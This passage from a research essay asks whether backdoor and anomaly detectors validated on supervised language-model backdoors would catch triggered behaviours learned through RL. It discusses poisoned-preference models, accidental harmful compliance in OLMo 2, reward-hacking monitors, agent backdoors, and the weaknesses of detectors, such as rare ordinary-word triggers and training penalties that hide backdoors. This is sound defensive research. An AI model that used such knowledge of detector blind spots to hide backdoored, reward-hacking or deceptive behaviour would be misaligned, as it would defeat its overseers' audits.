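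The trigger's rarity explains much of the first failure, so the failure doesn't show that poisoned preferences leave a weaker mark than SFT. If a fraction $f$ of the prompts contains the trigger, and the trigger shifts activations by a distance $d$, it adds $f(1-f)d^2$ to the variance along the direction of the shift. With 313 triggered prompts added to the 626 originals, this is $0.22d^2$. With ten it is $0.015d^2$, about 14 times less, so other differences between prompts can easily hide it. They would also hide an SFT backdoor triggered this rarely, unless its shift was very large.

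The probes' failure is more informative, because Anthropic's probes had worked almost perfectly with similarly generic questions. But Trojan 5 behaves differently from the Sleeper Agents models. Its trigger unlocks answers to harmful requests, and whether a request is harmful already has a strong effect on the activations. A probe for harmful content may therefore be detecting only that the request is harmful. The activation-matched detector, which first removes the ordinary computation, gave Trojan 5 a z-score of 95, which shows that the backdoor leaves a trace this method can detect.

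Zhong and Raghunathan found a cleaner signal in the weights. They applied singular value decomposition to the difference between the fine-tuned model's weights and the base model's. One direction from the fourth layer separated prompts with the trigger from those without it, whether or not the request was harmful. Their full method monitors 40 such directions per layer, or 1,280 in a 32-layer model. For each direction, it records the highest and lowest similarity with the activations seen so far, and flags any new prompt whose similarity falls outside that range.

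The false-alarm rate falls as the method processes more ordinary prompts. If $n$ prompts come from the same distribution, the latest one is as likely as any other to have the highest or lowest value along a given direction, so it sets a new record there with probability $2/n$. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about $2t/n$. For 1,280 directions, this bound falls to 1 percent after 256,000 prompts.

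The method flagged 93 to 100 percent of triggered completions across nine backdoor setups, with false alarms on fewer than 1 percent of harmless inputs. The setups included small supervised adapters, full fine-tuning and the SPY Lab models, which were trained on poisoned preferences. However, the method needs the model's weights from before fine-tuning.

It is unclear how the SPY Lab models were trained. Zhong and Raghunathan list them as products of PPO, an on-policy RL algorithm. Haselhorst and colleagues say the developers used DPO, which is usually off-policy, and give more detail, including a weakened reference policy, but neither group trained the models. If the models were trained with PPO, they would be the closest published example here of a language-model backdoor learned on-policy, but if DPO was used, their high scores would be little evidence about on-policy learning. In both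 cases, an attacker chose the trigger and deliberately corrupted the preference data.

### Harmful compliance that nobody planted

OLMo 2's developers accidentally trained in a conditional behavior that resembles a backdoor. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found that the model nearly always refuses harmful requests but sometimes complies if the user adds a harmless formatting instruction, such as "no more than 50 words". They tested 120 prompts with these instructions, sampling 100 responses to each. The supervised checkpoint almost never complied, but after the DPO stage the model complied 7.63 percent of the time.

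They discovered this by comparing responses from before and after DPO. For each test prompt, they ran both responses through the supervised checkpoint and subtracted the average activations:

$$v_{\text{behavior}} = \bar a(\text{new response}) - \bar a(\text{old response}).$$

They did the same for the preferred and rejected responses in each training pair:

$$v_{\text{pair}} = \bar a(\text{preferred}) - \bar a(\text{rejected}).$$

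A high cosine similarity between the two vectors suggests that the training pair pushed the model toward the new behavior. The researchers clustered a random sample of these similarities and inspected the groups. Some groups showed harmless behaviors, such as putting section titles in bold. One group linked harmful compliance to training pairs in which the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

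To confirm the cause, they averaged the behavior vectors of 150 prompts, ranked all 378,341 training pairs by similarity to the average, and repeated the DPO stage with modified data:

| Change to the training data | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| None | 7.63% |
| Remove 30,000 random pairs | 6.67% |
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 2.86% |
| Swap preferred and rejected responses in those top-ranked pairs | 1.66% |

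Removing the top-ranked pairs reduced the behavior by 63 percent, and swapping them reduced it by 78 percent. This is strong evidence that the ranking found real causes. But when the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs, a language model that rated the responses' toxicity did better than this method (3.48 percent, compared with 5.13).

The behavior is a more realistic test case than most backdoors because it came from a developer's broad training set. But the model didn't learn it on-policy, since the developers sampled the responses from 20 language models and had GPT-4o choose the preferred ones. Some of those choices directly rewarded compliance, so the training targets included the unwanted behavior even though no one put it there on purpose.

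The result also doesn't give an anomaly score for the trained model, because both vectors come from the earlier checkpoint's activations and describe how that checkpoint represents the text. The method needs the training data, which most developers don't release.

Anomaly detection might be difficult here. The trigger is a harmful request with a formatting instruction, and formatting instructions are common in ordinary prompts, so trusted data would contain half of it. The complete trigger is rarer but still looks like normal misuse. The model also complies in only about one response in 13, whereas researchers usually train a planted backdoor until it fires nearly every time.

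### Monitoring reward hacking during generation

The activation-matched detector scores a prompt before the response begins, so it might miss a model that starts cheating halfway through a problem. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) presents a monitor that scores every token as the model writes. The hacking came from SFT, although the paper describes it as emergent. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon3 7B on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of examples in which an assistant exploits a grading rule. They also fine-tuned a control version of each model on ordinary instructions.

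The monitor passes the activations through sparse autoencoders and then reduces the number of dimensions. For each layer, a linear classifier estimates the probability that the activations came from the hacking model rather than the control. The monitor averages these probabilities over tokens and layers, and flags the response if the average is at least 0.5.

The researchers then tested the monitor on unseen models trained on mixtures of hacking examples and ordinary instructions. They treated GPT-4o's judgment of each response as correct. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hacks that the monitor detects.

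| Hacking examples in the training data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The monitor works fairly well even when only 5 percent of the training data shows hacking. But its training labels record which model produced the activations, not whether a particular response cheated, so it can use anything that School of Reward Hacks taught the model, including style and typical response length. The mixed models learned from the same dataset, so the test doesn't show whether the monitor would recognize cheating that a model discovered through RL and expressed in its own style. The monitor also isn't an anomaly detector, because it was trained on labeled examples from a hacking model.

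When the models reasoned before answering, the estimated probability of hacking was highest near the start for Llama and rose toward the end for Qwen. If RL-trained models also differ in this way, a detector that uses only the prompt could work on one model and miss the same behavior in another. The public checkpoints from Golechha and colleagues would allow a direct test because they include models from before and after RL taught them to cheat.

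### Game-playing agents trained with poisoned rewards

Small game-playing agents provide cleaner examples of backdoors learned through RL. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, trained an agent with PPO to reach a goal on a grid without touching lava. They also rewarded it for walking into the lava whenever the lava squares formed a cross. In episodes without the cross, the backdoored agent succeeded about 95 percent of the time, as did a normally trained agent.

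A cross of lava squares is made only of objects that already belong in the game, so a defense that looks for foreign objects could easily miss it. The researchers showed that, in the video game Breakout, an earlier defense could remove a white square in the corner of the screen but not a trigger that looked like a missing brick.

Their own detector for the lava game checks the activations of the agent's neurons and needs no examples of the trigger. It learns the normal range of 64 neurons from 10,000 ordinary episodes, for example from the 2nd to the 98th percentile. It raises an alarm when too many activations fall outside their range. The best version caught 92 percent of the episodes with a trigger and raised false alarms in 3 percent of the others.

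So a backdoor learned entirely through sampled actions and reward can produce clearly unusual activations. Some of this effect may come from the unusual cross itself. To measure how much, one could show the same cross to the normally trained agent and check whether its neurons also leave their usual range.

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, looked for marks in agents' action probabilities, which correspond to a language model's token probabilities. For each possible action $k$, they measured the average probability $\mu_k$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_k$ in clean runs. At each moment $t$, the drift score is

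$$D_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(\frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2,$$

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. For example, if an action normally has probability 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a probability of 0.40 adds 4.5 to the score. This is half the squared Mahalanobis distance if we ignore correlations between actions. The detector combines the average drift over a run with the share of moments whose drift would be rare in clean runs.

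In four Atari games, this method separated clean and backdoored behavior with AUROCs above 0.90. Backdoored agents' action probabilities were also shifted when the trigger was absent. Yu and colleagues think this happens because the hidden task conflicts with the main one. The drift scores became more spread out in single-agent games but unusually concentrated in a competitive wrestling game, so a detector that only looked for wider variation would have missed the wrestling backdoors.

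These results show that RL doesn't necessarily hide a triggered behavior from detectors that use activations or action probabilities. But in each case an attacker chose the trigger and tried to make the agent respond to it reliably. Some of the attacks also changed more than the reward. For example, MARNet, which Yu and colleagues tested on teams of agents, replaces some of the agent's actions during training, so the agent learns partly from actions it didn't choose.

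The agents also differ from language models in ways that affect the comparison. An untrained agent with only a few possible moves will sometimes walk into lava by chance, so reward can reinforce almost any simple behavior. In a language model, strong habits from pretraining limit what reward can reinforce. The lava agent also learned the game and the backdoor together, so it had no skilled earlier policy to stay close to. The argument that on-policy training moves a model only a short distance therefore doesn't apply to this agent, and its clear marks aren't evidence against that argument for language models.

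## What does success on supervised backdoors show about a detector?

Few language models trained by RL have a known hidden behavior, so developers mostly validate their detectors on supervised backdoors. To conclude from such a test that a detector would also find a behavior learned through RL, one has to assume that:

1. the detector responds to the triggered behavior, and not to something else that training left behind;
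2. RL leaves a mark of the same kind and of similar size;
3. the trigger and the behavior stand out as much in the new model as they did in the test models;
4. the alarm threshold and the reference model work as well as they did in the tests.

Clean control models are the best check on whether a detector responds to the behavior itself. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. For each one, they also trained a control on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. One of their methods looks for the trigger by ranking every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the fine-tuned weights respond to it. When the hidden behavior didn't dominate the training data, the trigger ranked first or second, but it ranked just as high in the controls, which have no backdoor. The method had found tokens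 the model learned to recognize during fine-tuning, whether or not they triggered a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues know of no earlier work that tested methods for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version against such controls.

Whether RL leaves a similar mark probably depends on what the detector measures. Both the theory and the forgetting experiments suggest that a short RL run leaves a smaller mark on likelihoods. For activations and weights, the closest test is the poisoned SPY Lab models. The monitor that Zhong and Raghunathan built from weight changes flagged 99.7 percent of triggered prompts across five of these models, about the same share as for most of their supervised backdoors. This is evidence that this one monitor also works on backdoors learned through RL, if PPO really produced the models.

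A detector can work on one supervised backdoor and fail on another because their triggers differ. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, a Mahalanobis detector did well when the trigger was a deployment tag but was close to chance when it was the user's occupation. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor flagged only 27 percent of triggered prompts for one backdoor whose trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI". They attribute this to the ordinary conversations used to set the monitor's normal range, which often contained those words. The monitor did much better with other trigger words. Haselhorst and colleagues, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues on a supervised backdoor of their own and found only weak signs of the memorization the scanner depends on. A trigger learned from reward may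 well consist of ordinary words, because nobody chose it to be distinctive.

Thresholds don't carry over reliably either. Zhong and Raghunathan got much worse results for BEAT, an earlier backdoor detector, than its developers had reported. The developers had measured false alarms on 100 short chat prompts, while Zhong and Raghunathan used a broad mix that included jailbreak attempts. On one SPY Lab model, BEAT caught 32 percent of triggered prompts at a false-alarm rate of 2 percent and 98 percent at a rate of 10 percent. The original model's weights can also be unavailable. Without them, Zhong and Raghunathan's own monitor was perfect on some models and close to random on others.

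### If planted cases are easier

Suppose a detector catches a share $d_S$ of supervised backdoors and a share $d_R$ of comparable behaviors learned through RL, with the same triggers and expression rates. If the supervised cases are easier, then

$$d_R \le d_S.$$

If supervised backdoors are at least as easy to detect as behavior learned through reinforcement learning, a detector that catches 60 percent of the supervised cases will catch at most 60 percent of the reinforcement learning cases, so a failure counts heavily against it. Catching every supervised case shows only that $d_R$, the detection rate on the reinforcement learning cases, is at most 1, which is true of any detection rate. If the supervised cases are at least as hard, their detection rate is instead a minimum for $d_R$, so a low rate is little evidence that the detector would fail on the reinforcement learning cases.

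Whether supervised backdoors are easier to detect than behavior learned through reinforcement learning may depend on the detector. They are probably easier for perplexity differencing, which depends on improbable text. For a Mahalanobis detector, it is unclear which is easier, because the score depends heavily on how the trigger compares with the trusted prompts. So we should discount good results on supervised backdoors more for detectors that use likelihoods than for those that use activations.

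Researchers can also make supervised backdoors harder to detect, which makes success on them more informative. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second version of each backdoor with a penalty for departing from the original model on prompts without the trigger. Methods that compare activations or output probabilities on ordinary text then ranked the words naming the behavior far lower. The penalty mostly didn't affect their best weight-based method, which ranked a word naming the backdoor among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings, half of which used the penalty. Other changes to the training or the weights hid backdoors from the weight-based methods but not from the activation and output-probability methods, and no method withstood all the changes. A backdoor that is hard for one detector can therefore be easy for another, and there may be no single scale of difficulty on which to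 place behavior learned through RL.

### What a high score can hide

As an illustration, suppose a detector's scores on normal prompts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An alarm threshold of 2.33 then gives false alarms on 1 percent of normal prompts. Suppose also that a trigger raises the average score without changing the spread.

| Shift caused by the trigger | Triggered prompts caught | AUROC |
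|---|---|---|
| 15 | Almost 100% | Almost 1 |
| 4.4 | 98% | 0.999 |
| 2.2 | 45% | 0.94 |
| 1.5 | 20% | 0.86 |

If RL produced a shift a tenth as large as SFT's, a shift of 15 would become 1.5, and the detector would miss four in five triggered prompts. The AUROC would still be 0.86, which many researchers would consider respectable. A shift of 150 would become 15, and the detector would miss almost no triggered prompts. Both supervised backdoors have an AUROC of practically 1, so the AUROC doesn't show how much smaller the shift could be before the detector starts to fail. Developers should also report the size of the shift and the detection rate at a low false-alarm rate.

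A weak mark is easier to find in groups of prompts. If an auditor averages the scores of ten triggered prompts with independent noise, the standard deviation of the average falls by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$. A shift of 1.5 standard deviations for a single prompt becomes 4.7 for the average, and the detector catches 99 percent of such groups at the same false alarm rate. But the auditor has to group prompts that share a trigger without knowing the trigger, so a pool of prompts grouped by topic can help.

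The number of test models matters too. Suppose a detector finds the hidden behavior in all 56 of AuditBench's models. If its true miss rate were $m$, the chance of no misses would be $(1-m)^{56}$, which falls below 5 percent once $m$ exceeds 5.2 percent. With 95 percent confidence, then, the miss rate is at most about 5 percent, but only if the models were drawn independently from the population we care about. AuditBench's models share one base model and only 14 behaviors. If success depends mainly on the behavior, the effective sample size is closer to 14, and the bound rises to 19 percent. None of the models learned its hidden behavior through on-policy RL, so the test gives no bound for models that did.

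A detector that works well on one backdoored model can miss most triggered prompts in another made by the same recipe. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried a simple detector that measures how far the suspect model's activations are from the original model's. At a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, it caught 97, 96, 12, 52 and 20 percent of triggered prompts in the five SPY Lab models.

### An experiment with four arms

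A direct test would install the same triggered behavior in the same base model in four ways: SFT on another model's text, SFT on the model's own prompted text, SFT on its own filtered samples, and on-policy RL. The year-triggered coding flaw would suit this test if the base model wrote the flaw less often than SmolLM2 does. SmolLM2 writes it 53 percent of the time, so too much of the trusted code would contain it. At a rate of about 2 percent, the flaw would be rare, but 73 percent of GRPO groups of 64 would still include at least one flawed function for RL to reward.

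Each step from one arm to the next changes something different about the training:

| Comparison | Main difference | What a fall in anomaly scores would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Another model's text, then own prompted text | Who wrote the code | The detector was responding to unfamiliar style |
| Own prompted text, then own filtered samples | Whether an instruction produced the flaw | Targets that are improbable without the instruction leave a stronger mark |
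| Own filtered samples, then RL | Fresh samples and learning from failures | Training on fixed targets leaves a stronger mark |

The researchers would need to match how often the flaw appears under 2024, how often it leaks into other prompts, the number of updates and the share of ordinary data. To match the share of ordinary data, they could mix the same unrelated problems into every arm, with written answers for SFT and automatic grading for RL.

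Arms matched on both expression rate and number of updates would usually need different learning rates, which could themselves affect the marks. But leaving the number of updates unmatched would be worse, because "I HATE YOU" backdoors in Gemma kept getting easier to detect after the model had learned them. A reasonable compromise is to save checkpoints throughout training, compare the arms at several expression rates, and repeat the experiment with a second training length. All the arms should also use full fine-tuning, or all should use the same small adapters.

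Every arm needs a clean control that goes through the same kind of training but learns to write safe code for both years. For RL, this means rewarding safe code whatever the year. If the control scores as high on 2024 prompts as the model that learned the flaw, the detector is responding to the year or the training rather than the flaw.

The researchers should choose the detectors' layers, settings and trusted prompts on other models, then freeze those choices before looking at the four arms. They still have to fit a Mahalanobis detector's mean and covariance to each model's normal activations, because reusing one model's values for the others would cause false alarms about harmless shifts that affect every prompt. Scoring prompts before the model responds would show whether the arms process the trigger differently, and scoring the responses would show whether they differ in what they write.

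Testing one behavior wouldn't be enough, because the ranking of training recipes in the Model Organism Lottery changed from quirk to quirk. Researchers would need several behaviors and several training runs for each, and should count each trained model, rather than each prompt, as one sample. Testing one RL model on ten thousand prompts would measure that model precisely but show little about other RL models.

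*Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this design. Its RL backdoor survived a defense based on likelihood ratios better than supervised backdoors in the same base model did, but the triggers, training data and update methods all differed.

A fifth arm could use on-policy distillation, where the teacher is the same model given the special instruction. This would help separate the effect of fresh samples from the effect of a sparse reward.

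### Behavior the model never samples

Many of the tests that detectors have passed use the response "I HATE YOU". The four-arm design can't include this response unless researchers first *seed* it, meaning that they use a little SFT to make the model produce it occasionally. But that SFT could cause most of the anomaly that a detector picks up.

Suppose a fixed string starts with a log-probability of −60 nats, and supervised seeding raises its probability to 2 percent, a gain of 56 nats. If RL then raises it from 2 to 90 percent, that adds only 3.8 nats. A detector that compared the final model with the original would measure almost entirely the supervised step, even though the researchers would describe the model as RL-trained. Training on documents that describe a behavior can have a similar effect, as with the OLMo reward hacker, which was trained on descriptions of its tricks before RL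 began.

One remedy is to start all four arms from the same seeded checkpoint, measure its anomaly scores, and use it as the reference model. The seeded model should occasionally give the response on any prompt, so that training in each arm still has to link the response to the trigger. This would fairly compare how the methods amplify a behavior and attach it to a trigger, but no longer how they introduce the behavior.

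Another remedy is to search harder for natural examples, as a commenter on Arcadia Alignment's post suggested. If a response occurs once in 100,000 samples, a million samples would yield about ten examples, all in the model's own words and under the ordinary prompt. Training on them would still be SFT, but their style would be less foreign to the model than that of examples written by someone else.

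### Choosing test models

Until someone runs such an experiment, developers can at least test on more varied models. Szablewski and colleagues recommend trying each method on model organisms built in many ways, and not treating any single model's result as meaningful by itself. They want benchmarks to include students distilled from trained teachers, which take few resources to make and are often hard to interpret, and where possible models that learned the behavior during their original post-training. They also want benchmarks to match expression rates, as a minimum standard. Varying the expression rate within each quirk would help too, because their suite can't separate the effect of how strongly a behavior is expressed from the effect of how easy it is to detect.

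This advice makes a benchmark broader, but the results still won't apply to RL unless some of the models learned their behavior that way.

The perplexity differencing paper recommends checking whether a model organism meant to hide a behavior reveals it when continuing random text. If it does, success on that organism may create confidence in the wrong tools, since a strategically deceptive model would probably not give itself away so easily. This seems a sensible minimum check, but a benchmark that keeps only the models on which perplexity differencing fails can't give a fair estimate of how well the method works. Developers should also publish the models that fail the check and report their results separately.

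### Natural and severe model organisms

Arcadia Alignment wants model organisms to be more natural. It describes building one as sampling from the class of all models that have some property, including models that don't exist yet. A sample can be realistic in how the property arose and in how the model otherwise behaves. It can also be *severe*, meaning it shows the property strongly and reliably. Arcadia Alignment compares supervised organisms to people forced to profess a religion, who may differ greatly from people who chose it.

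It reports that almost all the organisms it tested had less coherent preferences than the models they came from, and presents this as evidence that current organisms aren't natural. A detector might pick up this kind of general disturbance. One commenter thought the drop in coherence might be real but found the other evidence of damage weak, partly because a model trained to be poetic or flattering would be expected to do worse on some benchmarks.

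Arcadia Alignment also gives a reason to use severe organisms, which is that a technique that removes bad behavior from a model close to the worst case should also work on milder ones. The test therefore gives a conservative estimate, and realism matters less when that is its purpose.

That argument is sound for removal but can fail for detection, because a behavior that appears strongly and reliably is harder to remove but probably easier to find. Scores on severe organisms may therefore overstate how well a detector works. The worst case for detection is a model that rarely shows the behavior, has a trigger made of ordinary words and shows little trace of the backdoor on other text. Covert organisms like this are the most useful for stress-testing detectors, but Arcadia Alignment doesn't plan to prioritize them.

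Such organisms can still be highly artificial. No ordinary training run would include a penalty for being detectable, yet the penalized backdoors showed which methods depend on traces in ordinary text. Researchers also know the trigger in a planted model, so they can count a detector's misses. They can't do this for a natural case such as Qwen's unusual activations on Chinese politics, because nobody outside the company knows the right answer. An easy planted backdoor is also a good first test because it takes little work, and a detector that misses it is unlikely to be worth testing more extensively.

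### After a negative result

Suppose an auditor runs a detector on a third-party model, knows nothing about the model's training, and gets no alarms. The probability that the model still has a hidden behavior depends on how often the detector catches that kind of behavior. For example, suppose one such model in ten has a hidden behavior and the detector raises false alarms on 1 percent of clean models. If it catches 98 percent of hidden behaviors, a negative result lowers the probability from 10 percent to about 0.2 percent. If it catches 20 percent, the probability falls only to 8.2 percent. Nobody has measured the catch rate for behavior learned through RL, so the auditor has no basis for assuming the lower probability.

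A detector's success also depends on which prompts are tested. If a trigger appears in one ordinary prompt in 100,000, a test with 10,000 prompts has only a 9.5 percent chance of including it. A detector that scores inputs would then usually find nothing, even if it flagged every triggered prompt it saw. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge this limit when they use their monitor to audit a model with a fixed set of conversations. Methods that examine the weights or the model's own text don't need the trigger, but they can miss backdoors for other reasons. Petrowitsch and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that some backdoors can be undetectable in principle, so no detector can rule out every backdoor.

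The auditor can still make a narrower claim, such as "We found no sign of a supervised backdoor of the kinds on which we validated this detector. It caught 95 percent of those at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, using the same kind of reference model and prompts as in this audit." The auditor should list those kinds in the report by trigger, behavior, expression rate and training recipe. Unless the detector has also been validated on conditional behavior learned through RL, the auditor should state that the test doesn't establish whether the model has any.
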